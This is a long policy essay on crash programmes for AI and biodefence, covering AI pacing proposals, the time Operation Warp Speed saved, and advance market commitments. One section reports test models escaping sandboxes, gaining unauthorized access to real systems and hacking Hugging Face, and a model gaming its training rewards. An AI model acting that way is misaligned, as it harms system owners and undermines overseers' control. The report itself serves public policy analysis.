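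In October 2026, Jeff Coller, who heads an RNA research centre at Johns Hopkins University, called for a permanent Operation Warp Speed against engineered diseases, which Congress would establish by law and fund. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using AI to design hundreds of virus genomes, 16 of which worked when they built them. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but Coller fears that AI will soon design pathogens faster than people can make vaccines against them. He thinks the international goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen is too slow for an engineered one, which doctors might notice only when patients fell ill.

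Coller's programme would keep factories ready all the time instead of hiring them in a crisis. Every year, the programme would have to produce a countermeasure to a made-up virus by a deadline and publish the result. He gives no budget. He also co-founded a trade group for messenger RNA medicines, whose members would presumably get some of the contracts.

The market failure is clearest for vaccines against diseases that don't exist yet, because nobody will buy them. The government has already tried keeping a factory on standby, but Emergent BioSolutions, which ran it, won its Covid contract despite failing the readiness test. Publishing the results of a yearly test would make such a failure harder to ignore, though officials would still need another factory to use.

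In a November 2026 Townhall article, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes a second White House accord in which every frontier developer would pledge at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. By one estimate he cites, the share is now below 40%. The outside evaluators that the companies accepted under the first accord would check compliance. Thayer also wants the president to direct the Genesis Mission toward curing cancer before his term ends in January 2029.

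A company that went from 40% to 75% would cut the computing it has left for research and training from 60% of its total to 25%. That would slow this work at first, but once the company's total computing had grown 2.4 times, 25% of it would equal the original 60%. Serving more customers would also bring in revenue to buy more chips. The pledge would therefore delay self-improving AI, but the companies would still be heading toward it unless the pledged share rose again later.

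### Why the idea gained ground in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported a week later that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a number that later passed 1,300. The signatories believed their companies could be close to automating AI research, and they feared that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

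The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown. They explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories disagreed about a good deal. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

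Both leading companies then stopped some of their training. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also kept many jobs involving its new Astra models on hold until it could move them to stricter security, because it had decided that Astra might have critical hacking ability. It moved safety and alignment work first.

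Anthropic's reasons were similar. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, because a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, but most of that training had resumed by then.

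Anthropic had already lost time to safety problems before the summer. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing faulty tasks faster than staff could catch them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

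These pauses are good evidence that the companies will give up some speed when something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that they want slower AI in general, since each pause covered only part of the work and lasted weeks. Anthropic distinguishes putting safety first inside one company from pacing the whole field, which it says needs government and industry to coordinate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for the second kind in September. He wanted companies to slow the rate at which models improve so that safety work could catch up, and gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents would do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

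1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

Amodei said that some of the coordination in the second step would be legally difficult without government support. Thayer opposes exempting the companies from competition law, and thinks the accord makes an exemption unnecessary. Altman backed Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed the call, but doubted that research itself would slow and suggested that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for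 legislation.

Sceptics can point out that Amodei wrote shortly before his company's stock market listing, and that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to more computing. Even so, a government that offered to pay these companies for speed would be paying for something their leaders say they want less of. The leaders say they want more safety work, but competition puts any company that does it alone at a disadvantage.

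### Preparing to pace automated research

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed a way to turn the letter into policy. Officials and companies would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safer work. That could be serving customers and building applications, much as Thayer wants, or safety research and public defences. The institute doesn't think today's automation justifies doing this, and it says that AI under its version of pacing might still improve much faster than it does now.

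Of its 23 recommendations, the ones that include a price are cheap. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. CAISI could place staff inside the companies and use push funding to pay for some of their safety teams' computing. Another $80 million a year would go to an early-warning network for new pathogens. The America First Policy Institute, where Thayer works, has suggested $50–100 million a year for CAISI.

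The institute also wants a consortium to develop ways of checking what other people's AI chips are doing. Rival companies and countries won't agree to limits if they can't tell who is cheating, and at present they would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shutting data centres down. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. Philanthropists would fund prizes. One contest would give each team a small cluster of chips and a mock agreement to keep, and a team could win money by breaking the agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken it.

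Some of the recommendations would speed up American AI directly, such as those for more electricity, easier construction of data centres and tighter limits on China's access to chips. The institute argues that a longer lead gives the United States more time to deal with the risks, but this only works if someone uses the time to do so.

### Objections

Some officials reject any slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump turned down Amodei's idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. This opposition is a serious obstacle to Amodei's plan but a much smaller one to Coller's, which doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the August recommendations, aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm a clumsy regulator could do, so they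 tried to choose measures that would be worth having either way.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for problems such as rewards that a model could get by cheating. Such tasks also teach the intended skill badly, so fixing them probably made the models both safer and more capable. The Institute for Progress accepts that safety research can have this effect, and says it could allow automated AI research to continue. The summer's pauses suggest that security work can speed up AI even more directly, since OpenAI and Anthropic lost weeks of training because their test environments weren't secure. Public money for better environments might have saved them more time than public money for chips, although only weeks. Air filters and pathogen monitoring don't make AI more capable.

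It is also hard to say when safety work has succeeded. The FDA could set vaccine makers a target of at least 50% efficacy. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed, so a company could pass a safety test and still have an unsafe model. Coller's yearly drill is easier to score because it is timed, but it can't show that a vaccine protects people from a virus that doesn't exist. Thayer's 75% is harder to apply than it looks, because an evaluator has to decide whether a start-up that uses a model to do AI research counts as an ordinary customer.

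Alignment and chip checking may be neglected, but they are young fields, so they fit a crash programme badly by D'Souza and colleagues' test of mature science. Curing cancer by January 2029 is an even worse fit. Thayer argues that computing power, rather than ideas, may now limit medical research, but a promising drug would still need human trials, and cancer trials often follow patients for years.

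Repairing software is a better fit because AI can already find security flaws. One of the Institute for Progress's security projects, Operation Patchlight, would use frontier models to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source code, and would give free computing to the people who defend critical infrastructure. It would take three years, but the institute expects Chinese organizations to have models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, and Patchlight was still only a proposal in August.

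## How much time Operation Warp Speed saved

Laye's evidence that a crash programme could deliver AIR-10 within a year was that Warp Speed had delivered vaccines in that time. His argument runs together three questions that people often confuse:

- How quickly did the vaccines arrive?
- How much was each month of speed worth?
- How many months did the programme itself save?

According to the blog Maximum Progress, scientists designed the vaccines "essentially over a weekend" in January 2020. Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccines at Velocity*, count about nine months from the first human trials to authorization. Economists have studied the value of getting vaccines a month sooner in depth, but hardly anyone has tried to measure how many months the programme saved, and most published figures are based on assumptions.

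RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed* (2025) credits the programme with letting the economy reopen "far sooner than many expected". Conversable Economist's *Lives Saved from Vaccination* (2021) compares the programme's $18 billion cost with all the deaths that vaccines averted, and suggests that no government programme may ever have had a better ratio of benefit to cost. Neither separates the effect of the programme from the effect of the vaccines. The economist Alex Tabarrok was more careful in testimony published as the Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*. He valued three billion courses of vaccine at $17.4 trillion and said Warp Speed deserved credit for a significant part of that, though "certainly not all".

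### What a month was worth

President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers made the first official estimate in summer 2020, according to the White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20*. It estimated that the programme would be worth $155 billion if it brought vaccines forward by one month, and that having a vaccine by 1 January 2021 would be worth nearly $2.4 trillion. At $155 billion a month, $2.4 trillion would be more than fifteen months' worth, so the Council was evidently comparing January 2021 with a much later vaccine, or with none. Neither number measures how much sooner the programme would deliver a vaccine.

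*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the $390 billion gain that D'Souza and colleagues attribute to having factory capacity three months sooner. Its model, like the Athey estimates that D'Souza and colleagues use, allows for related vaccines failing together. It also accounts for each country's expected deaths and economic losses. The paper compares three levels of at-risk manufacturing. With none, the United States would finish vaccinating in October 2021. With the capacity that companies and governments built, it would finish in July, a gain of $389.9 billion. With the larger amount that the paper recommends, it would finish in March, a gain of $556.9 billion.

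The three months come largely from the model's assumptions. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that a buyer who pays for early factories gets the vaccine three to six months sooner, and calculated what that would be worth. Their baseline also assumes that nobody builds factories before approval. They note that Pfizer built capacity at its own risk, so some of the $390 billion would have come without government money.

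In their results, the first three months are worth about $130 billion each, but the four months between July and March add only about $42 billion each, partly because the model assumes that each extra dose does less good than the one before.

Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, found that a half-year regulatory delay in approving vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, or roughly $170 billion a month, according to a summary by the university's Becker Friedman Institute. The three estimates fall between $130 billion and $170 billion a month. Their closeness is reassuring, but the Council was judging its own president's programme, and Ahuja's group had been urging governments to spend far more.

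If getting vaccines a month sooner was worth $130 billion, about four days of extra speed would cover the program's commonly cited $18 billion cost. D'Souza and colleagues get less than one day because they use the pandemic's full daily cost. But a vaccine that arrives one day sooner prevents only part of a day's harm, because people still have to get vaccinated and build immunity.

Acharya et al. (2024), in *Vaccine Progress, Stock Prices, and the Value of Ending the Pandemic*, used share prices instead. They built a running forecast of how long a vaccine would take, based on the progress of trials during 2020, and measured how the stock market moved when the forecast changed. They concluded that ending the pandemic was worth 5–15% of total wealth. This again puts a value on speed but doesn't show who produced it.

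### Counting the lives

Estimates of American lives saved by the vaccines range from about 100,000 to more than two million, mainly because researchers compare what happened with different hypothetical scenarios.

D'Souza and colleagues take their figure of 235,000 deaths prevented from Steele and colleagues (2022), *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons*. Steele and colleagues counted only vaccinated adults, so the figure leaves out people who avoided infection because others were vaccinated.

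*Vaccinations Against COVID-19 May Have Averted Up To 140,000 Deaths* (Gupta, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) used differences in how quickly states vaccinated to estimate how many people would have died without vaccines. West Virginia, for example, had given 10 doses per 100 adults by 16 January 2021, while Idaho did not reach that level until 4 February, according to CIDRAP's *Early US vaccine efforts may have prevented 140K COVID deaths*. The paper estimated that vaccines had prevented 139,393 deaths by 9 May, a benefit worth between $625 billion and $1.4 trillion. States that vaccinate quickly may also be more careful in other ways, which would inflate the estimate.

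Estimates of millions of deaths averted come from simulations of a whole epidemic without vaccines. In one cited by Więcek and colleagues, vaccines avert up to two million American deaths in the first year. The results depend heavily on assumptions about behaviour, because people stay at home when they see a wave of deaths coming.

Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025) tried to account for behaviour in *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19*. Tomas Philipson was acting head of the Council of Economic Advisers when Warp Speed began. He and his co-authors compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, in the year from April 2021 with the number there would have been if conditions in the second half of 2020 had continued for a year. The difference was 99,873 lives, or about 699,000 years of life, worth $371.6 billion. The economy produced $933.1 billion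 more than it would have at its late-2020 rate.

That comparison is crude and could understate or overstate the vaccines' benefit. New variants killed many people in 2021, so a year without vaccines would probably have been worse than late 2020. But the economy was already recovering, and Congress was spending heavily on relief, so the vaccines can't account for all of the $933.1 billion. Philipson and colleagues also counted treatments, and said only that the speed was "partly due to" Warp Speed.

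Two studies examine timing, which is closer to what a speed programme changes. Więcek and colleagues work at 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They fitted an epidemic model to real deaths and vaccinations, then moved the start of vaccination 30, 60 or 90 days earlier. By 1 July 2021, that would have saved between 53,000 and 130,000 lives in the United States and between 10,000 and 48,000 in Britain. If the count runs to January 2022, the American range falls to 45,000–65,000, because people vaccinated earlier also lose protection earlier.

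However, these are lives that a faster programme might have saved. Simply reversing the figures would not show how many more people would have died under a slower one, because earlier shots would have come before the winter wave and later ones after it. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* estimates that if Americans had received their shots at half the actual pace, another 77,283 people would have died by 30 June 2021, with a plausible range of about 48,000 to 105,000.

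### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna and Pfizer used the same technology against the same virus, but only Moderna took development money from the US government. Comparing the two companies is the nearest thing to an experiment on the effect of that funding.

| | Moderna | Pfizer–BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteers vaccinated | 16 March 2020 | 23 April 2020 |
| Large trial began | 27 July | 27 July |
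| First efficacy result | 16 November | 9 November |
| FDA clearance | 18 December | 11 December |
| Doses due to the US by end of 2020 | About 15 million | 40 million |
| Doses supplied by then | About 18 million | 16 million |

Pfizer's dose figures come from NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021). GAO found that Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver 55 million doses together, which leaves 15 million for Moderna. The 18 million is Moderna's own figure from early January.

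Pfizer started human trials five weeks after Moderna, which took development money, but had its results a week earlier. Pfizer's chief business officer told Congress that the company had refused the money in order to "move as quickly as possible" into trials. The money may still have helped Moderna keep up with a much larger rival.

Moderna could raise some money on its own. It sold about $1.3 billion of shares in May 2020, days after the government announced Warp Speed, although the announcement may have encouraged the buyers. Its April award came before the programme existed, though NPR reports that officials later folded such awards into Warp Speed. The programme saved Moderna less time if we assume the company would have kept the April money anyway than if we assume it would have received nothing.

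Pfizer is an imperfect example of a company working alone. It signed its American order on 22 July, five days before its large trial began. Slaoui told NPR that Pfizer objected to matching its trial design to the others because it wasn't taking development money, and that he made the order conditional on Pfizer matching them. Pfizer also had the same FDA guidance as the other developers.

The company that took more manufacturing help did better against its target. Warp Speed assisted 23 factories, and its experts helped hire and train workers at plants run by companies other than Pfizer. Pfizer says officials visited its main vaccine factory in Michigan three times in 2020. Pfizer's production forecast for the year fell from 50 million doses in late summer to 22 million in early December, and then to 18 million. The company blamed slow supplies of raw materials and a later-than-expected trial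 result.

But Moderna had promised much less and sent most of its early doses to the American government. TIME reported in December 2020 that Pfizer expected to ship 50 million doses worldwide by the end of the year, about 20 million of them to the United States. So Pfizer probably made more vaccine than Moderna, even though it missed its American target by 60%. Ahuja and colleagues note that Pfizer later argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have sped up production.

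### What would have shortened the trials anyway

The biggest time saving came from research done in the years before 2020. D'Souza and colleagues credit a decade of publicly funded work on coronaviruses, on delivering messenger RNA into the body, and on stabilizing the protein that the vaccine teaches the immune system to recognize. They say Warp Speed could not have met its schedule without this research. It would have existed even without the programme.

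The trials also finished sooner because infections happened to rise sharply in the United States in autumn 2020. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill to show a difference between those who got the vaccine and those who got a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 170 people caught Covid, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 95%. If 20,000 people get the placebo and four in every thousand fall ill each month, the placebo group has 80 cases a month and reaches 162 in about two months. If the virus is half as common, it takes about four.

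Infections could speed up the trials only so much, because the FDA also required at least half of the volunteers to complete two months of safety follow-up. The first people in Pfizer's trial had their second dose in mid-August and reached two months in mid-October. Half of the volunteers had reached it by about the third week of November, when Pfizer applied. The autumn wave mostly kept the wait for enough infections from outlasting the safety follow-up.

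The German government's grant to BioNTech probably saved less time. Germany announced it in September 2020, after the large trial had begun, so it can't have done much to make that trial start sooner.

Some people think the vaccines could have come much sooner. The blog Maximum Progress points out that the FDA's advisers did not meet until 10 December, almost three weeks after Pfizer applied. It estimates that approval in mid-November would have saved 17,000 lives by a simple method and 112,000 by an epidemic model. It also argues that deliberately infecting a few hundred volunteers would have produced results by August. Więcek and colleagues think a faster conventional schedule could have produced the safety data by late August if companies had started large safety trials around April.

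Mass vaccination in August seems implausible because few doses would have been available. Pfizer struggled to supply 16 million doses in December, and Więcek and colleagues found that production would have limited American vaccinations if approval had come 90 days earlier. The three-week delay in November and December is a better criticism because doses were already in freezers, though Warp Speed did not control the FDA's schedule.

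Mulligan's *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation During a Pandemic* (2021) attributes the time that the programme saved to running trials alongside mass manufacturing and to "less bureaucratic dead time". Overlapping trials and manufacturing mainly saved time in the factories. The comparison with Pfizer suggests that the programme shortened the trials by a couple of months at most, and perhaps not at all. In March 2020, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said that a vaccine would take a year to eighteen months. The first shots came three to nine months earlier than he forecast, but part of that gap reflects the luck of finding an effective vaccine on the first attempt.

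### Britain and the European Union

Britain cleared the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020 and gave its first shot on 8 December, six days before the United States. The European Union cleared it on 21 December and started vaccinating a few days later. All three regulators were judging the same trial, so the dates show how quickly they reviewed the results but provide little evidence of how Warp Speed affected development. If the programme made the trial faster, Britain and Europe benefited too.

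A vaccine would probably have been available somewhere by the end of 2020 even without Warp Speed. Britain cleared Oxford and AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December 2020, relying mainly on trials in Britain and Brazil. The United States had ordered doses from AstraZeneca but had not run those trials.

The countries differ much more in supply. By the end of March 2021, nearly half of British people had received at least one dose, compared with about three in ten Americans and little more than one in ten people in the EU. The EU reached the March American level around mid-May, about six weeks later. Ahuja and colleagues describe the EU as having "invested conservatively" in 2020, and it signed its contract with Pfizer in November, four months after the US did. The EU is therefore a rough guide to what a rich economy got without an early programme on the American scale.

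The American lead over the EU is only a rough guide to the time saved, because the EU exported millions of doses while American factories supplied Americans first. Part of the lead therefore came from who got vaccine first, which did not speed up vaccination worldwide. Ahuja and colleagues found that the global benefit of early investment was about twice as large when factories could readily expand as when supply was fixed.

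Britain also did better than the United States without a programme as large as Warp Speed. It quickly approved two vaccines and lengthened the gap between doses from three weeks to twelve so that more people could get a first dose. The longer gap cost very little and, according to one study that Więcek and colleagues cite, averted 10,000 deaths.

In January 2021 the White House claimed that the United States had the highest vaccination rate in the G20, ahead of Britain. By 11 January the United States had given a first dose to 7.7 million people, about 2.3% of its population. The British government counted about 2.3 million people at the same point, or 3.4%, so the American claim holds only for the number of people vaccinated, not the rate.

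### Doses against the 300 million target

At the launch in May 2020, Slaoui spoke of "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year. John Avellanet, a manufacturing consultant who wasn't involved, told NPR this was "a fantasy". The contracts with Pfizer and Moderna called for a more realistic 55 million, and the companies supplied about 34 million.

The official goal of 300 million doses set a firm date only for the first doses. GAO counted 63.7 million doses at the end of January, about 21% of the goal and 32% of what the two companies owed by the end of March. Supply then caught up quickly, leaving the programme only weeks late. According to daily counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), deliveries passed 100 million in early March, 200 million in early April and 300 million around the end of April.

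These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much time Moderna's vaccine saved. The two companies' contracts called for about 100 million doses each by the end of March. If Moderna had supplied nothing and Pfizer had supplied no more than it did, the country would have had about 150 million doses at the end of April instead of 300 million. It actually reached 150 million around 20 March, so without Moderna it would have been about six weeks behind. That is close to the EU's lag, though the similarity may be partly coincidence.

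Warp Speed probably saved no time getting vaccines into people's arms. By 11 January the companies had supplied well over 30 million doses, and fewer than 8 million people had received one. Officials were holding back second doses, but that explains only part of the gap. The White House said the country could double its pace to two million shots a day if every state and city performed as well as the typical one. State officials complained to NPR that the number of doses they were told to expect kept changing, which made clinics hard to plan. The pace picked up in the states that Gupta and colleagues studied. CIDRAP reports that the typical state took 19 days to go from 10 to 20 doses per 100 adults, then 24 days to go from 20 to 40.

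### Six weeks to five months

Putting the stages together gives a range for the time that the programme itself saved:

- **Development:** between nothing and two months. Pfizer, without development money, was as fast as Moderna.
- **Manufacturing:** between six weeks and three months. The low figure is the loss of Moderna's doses, and the high one is what Ahuja and colleagues assume if nobody had built factories early.
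- **Delivery:** nothing, since the doses were already waiting.

Operation Warp Speed saved an estimated six weeks to five months, with a best guess of about three months. Every American adult could sign up for a shot by 19 April 2021. Without Warp Speed, that date would probably have fallen between early June and mid-September.

Three months is far less than the nine years that "ten years to ten months" implies. But at $130 billion a month, saving even six weeks would be worth about $195 billion, more than six times what the government had committed by September 2021. The half-pace rollout, a fair approximation of a country without Moderna's vaccine, would have led to about 77,000 more deaths by the end of June.

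The weakest assumption is that Pfizer would have done the same without the programme. Much of the evidence supports this assumption. Pfizer agreed to work with BioNTech in March 2020, and according to Maximum Progress it completed a successful manufacturing run within about a hundred days, before it had an American order. But Slaoui told NPR that Pfizer wanted to be sure from the first day that there would be a market. If Pfizer would have built less, or waited for its trial results before building, the low end of the range is too low and the programme probably saved three months or more.

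## What a promise to buy can do where buyers already exist

Economists can say fairly precisely when a promise to buy, like the one Pfizer got, changes what a company does. It depends on how much the company expects to earn without the promise, which makes such a promise difficult to use for frontier AI.

### When a promise changes a company's decision

A company will usually pay for a risky project if p × R ≥ C, where p is the chance of success, R the revenue from success and C the cost. It therefore needs revenue of at least C ÷ p, which is four times the cost for a project with a one in four chance of success. The rule ignores running costs and the profit that investors expect, as do D'Souza and colleagues.

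A promise to buy adds to a project's revenue. It makes a difference only if that revenue would be below C ÷ p without the promise and at least C ÷ p with it.

Suppose a company could train a new model for $10 billion, with a 50% chance that it turns out well enough to sell. To break even on average, the company needs $20 billion if the model succeeds. If customers would pay $40 billion, the company expects $20 billion on average, twice its cost, so it trains the model. If the government promises another $5 billion for success, the company expects $22.5 billion and trains the same model, so the government should expect to pay $2.5 billion for something that was already going to happen.

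Now suppose another company could build a safety tool for $0.5 billion with a 25% chance of success. To break even on average, it would need to earn $2 billion if the tool worked. If customers would pay only $1 billion, the company would lose half its money on average, so it doesn't try. A government promise of another $1 billion makes the project just worth doing. The government would pay only if the tool worked, so its expected cost is $250 million. That is a tenth of what it would have spent on the frontier model, and this time the promise leads to an attempt that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

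The figures in both examples are invented. The real ones are company secrets, so a government would have to guess them before deciding how much to promise.

A promise can also help by removing doubt about future demand, which is closer to what happened with vaccines. Suppose a vaccine costs $1 billion to develop, has a 50% chance of working, and would earn $3 billion if the pandemic were still going when it was ready. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance of that, it expects to earn 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 billion, or $0.75 billion, and doesn't develop the vaccine. If the government guarantees $3 billion for a working vaccine even if the pandemic has ended, the company expects $1.5 billion and develops it. The guarantee costs the government extra only if the pandemic ends before the vaccine is ready, since it would otherwise have bought the vaccine.

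Advocates of a promise for frontier AI can fairly object that companies decide how much to spend as well as whether to spend. The company with the $10 billion model might raise its chance of success from 50% to 54% by spending another $2 billion. Four percentage points of $40 billion are worth only $1.6 billion, so it wouldn't spend the money. If the government promised another $10 billion for success, the four points would be worth $2 billion, which would just cover the extra spending.

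But a large reward for success is an expensive way to get slightly more effort from a company that is already trying hard. In this case, the government would owe $10 billion 54% of the time, an expected $5.4 billion, to get $2 billion of extra work. A grant of $0.4 billion towards the extra work would have the same effect, as long as officials could check that the company did it.

### Paying five companies to try

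Governments often want several companies to try at once. This makes pull funding expensive, because the reward has to be large enough to attract the company with the worst odds of success.

An early draft by D'Souza and colleagues illustrates this with five companies. Each would have to spend $1 billion, and their chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The published chapter keeps only the companies with 50% and 10% chances.

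The company with a 10% chance needs a reward of $10 billion. The five chances add up to 150%, so on average one and a half companies succeed and the government expects to pay $15 billion. If it covers everyone's costs instead, it pays $5 billion.

Ahuja and colleagues recommended that the government cover about 85% of each company's costs and offer a reward to get the company to pay the rest. Each company then has to put up only $150 million, and the weakest one needs a reward of $1.5 billion to do so.

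| | Pull only | Push only | 85% push, 15% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the government covers | None | $5 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Reward for each success | $10 billion | None | $1.5 billion |
| Expected rewards | $15 billion | None | $2.25 billion |
| Expected total | $15 billion | $5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Expected profit for the companies | $10 billion | None | $1.5 billion |

The published chapter repeats the advice about 85% without giving a total for it. In the two-company version the mixture would cost $2.6 billion.

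Economists call the companies' expected profit an information rent, because they can collect it only while the government doesn't know each company's true odds. Most of it goes to the strongest companies. With pull funding alone, the company with a 50% chance expects $5 billion from a project that costs $1 billion, even though it would have joined for a reward of $2 billion.

Push funding alone is cheapest in the table, but only because the figures are calculated as if officials knew which companies were serious. A sixth company might have a 1% chance of success and claim to have 10%. If the government paid all its costs, it would take the $1 billion. Under the mixture, it would have to risk $150 million for a 1% chance of winning $1.5 billion, which is worth only $15 million, so it would stay out. Any company with a true chance below 10% would lose money on average by joining, so officials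 wouldn't need to identify those companies.

For frontier AI, the profit in the bottom row would be the main problem. A reward for any company that built a certain kind of model would go mostly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are trying to build it anyway. If the government raised the reward to attract a company with a small chance of success, the leaders would get the increase too. The government could limit the reward to newcomers, but then it would be choosing companies, and one of the main attractions of pull funding is that it doesn't have to.

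The draft gives two reasons pull funding wouldn't have worked for the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Nobody could have written a detailed specification far enough in advance, and the government wanted one-off products for its own use, whereas Warp Speed needed hundreds of millions of doses. Frontier AI combines one-off development with large-scale supply. Training produces a single model, but serving customers then takes a lot of computing power. A promise to pay for each unit of use would mostly reward the company for adding capacity and do much less for the next model.

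### Why a promise needs a date

D'Souza and colleagues point out that a company with a guaranteed order can save money by building a small factory and filling the order slowly if the contract has no delivery dates.

Suppose the government orders 120 million doses at $20 each, or $2.4 billion in total. A $200 million factory could make them in twelve months, and a $600 million factory could make them in three. The company gets the same $2.4 billion either way, but with the bigger factory the money would arrive four and a half months earlier on average, which at 10% interest is worth about $90 million. No company would spend an extra $400 million for that. The government would have to add a bonus of at least $310 million for fast delivery, or pay for the bigger factory itself.

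Investors want a higher return when a contract ties bonuses and penalties to delivery dates, because a company can miss a date for reasons outside its control. Most companies also wouldn't accept a penalty large enough to match the harm from late vaccines. Push funding avoids these problems, because the government can ask the company to build early and cover the cost itself. Even a contract with dates doesn't guarantee supply, as Pfizer's late deliveries in 2020 showed.

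The leading AI companies are already hurrying to beat their rivals, and a bonus for finishing by a set date would add to the pressure that many of their employees want governments to help relieve. Such bonuses would be more useful for things that nobody is racing to build, such as a data centre that can keep out foreign spies. The government could also reduce the reward over time, for example from $1 billion in 2028 to $800 million in 2029, which would give the company a reason to hurry without penalizing it for being late.

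### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In the 2000s the bacterium was killing several hundred thousand young children a year, most of them in poor countries. A vaccine had been available in rich countries since 2000, but manufacturers had little reason to supply countries that couldn't pay.

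In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion through Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and the World Bank backed the money. *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, describes the commitment and its results. Slides about Warp Speed by D'Souza, Snyder and colleagues call the commitment "successful" and credit the directors of an economics centre with helping to create it. Kremer and Snyder are among those directors, so they were partly judging their own work.

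The commitment worked like this:

- A company received $7 a dose at first, and then no more than $3.50 a dose.
- In return, it had to supply a fixed number of doses every year for ten years.
- Its share of the $1.5 billion matched its share of the annual target of 200 million doses.

GSK and Pfizer signed first, in 2010, each agreeing to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Over ten years, each company would receive $1.05 billion for 300 million doses at $3.50, and the $225 million would raise the average price to about $4.25.

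The rule about yearly quantities discouraged slow delivery, because a company that planned a small factory would get a small share of the fund. Kremer and his colleagues thought that fixing the price in advance could prevent another problem. Once a company has built a factory for a product that only one buyer wants, the buyer can push the price down until it barely covers running costs. A company that expects this builds less, or nothing. Frontier AI companies hardly face this danger, since they have many customers.

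By 2020 there were three vaccines, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder estimated that more than 150 million children had been immunized and about 700,000 lives saved. They also found that use of the pneumococcal vaccine in the countries Gavi supported caught up with the rest of the world almost five years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries got without such a commitment. The comparison is useful, but it involves only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways. The estimate of 700,000 lives also overstates the commitment's effect, since many of those children might have been vaccinated later without it.

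The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the money was a subsidy for two very profitable companies that had already developed their vaccines. The timing supports this, since European regulators approved GSK's vaccine a few months before the commitment started and Pfizer's by the end of that year. The charity also thought the price was too high. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, didn't sign until 2020, and it charged $2 a dose.

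Kremer and his colleagues accept that the vaccines were nearly ready, and say the aim in such a case is to get factories built. I find that a convincing account of what the money did, but it makes the commitment poor evidence that a promise to buy can speed up invention.

The episode is relevant to a Warp Speed for AI because the vaccine already had buyers. Parents and governments in rich countries were paying for it, and the promise to buy extended supply to people who couldn't. The closest equivalent in AI would be paying to get existing models to users AI companies neglect, such as small water and power utilities that can't afford to search their own software for flaws.

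Other promises cover products that nobody would buy otherwise. A group called Frontier, unrelated to frontier AI, has committed $1.2 billion to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Hardly anyone has a selfish reason to pay for that, so nearly all the revenue has to come from promises like this.

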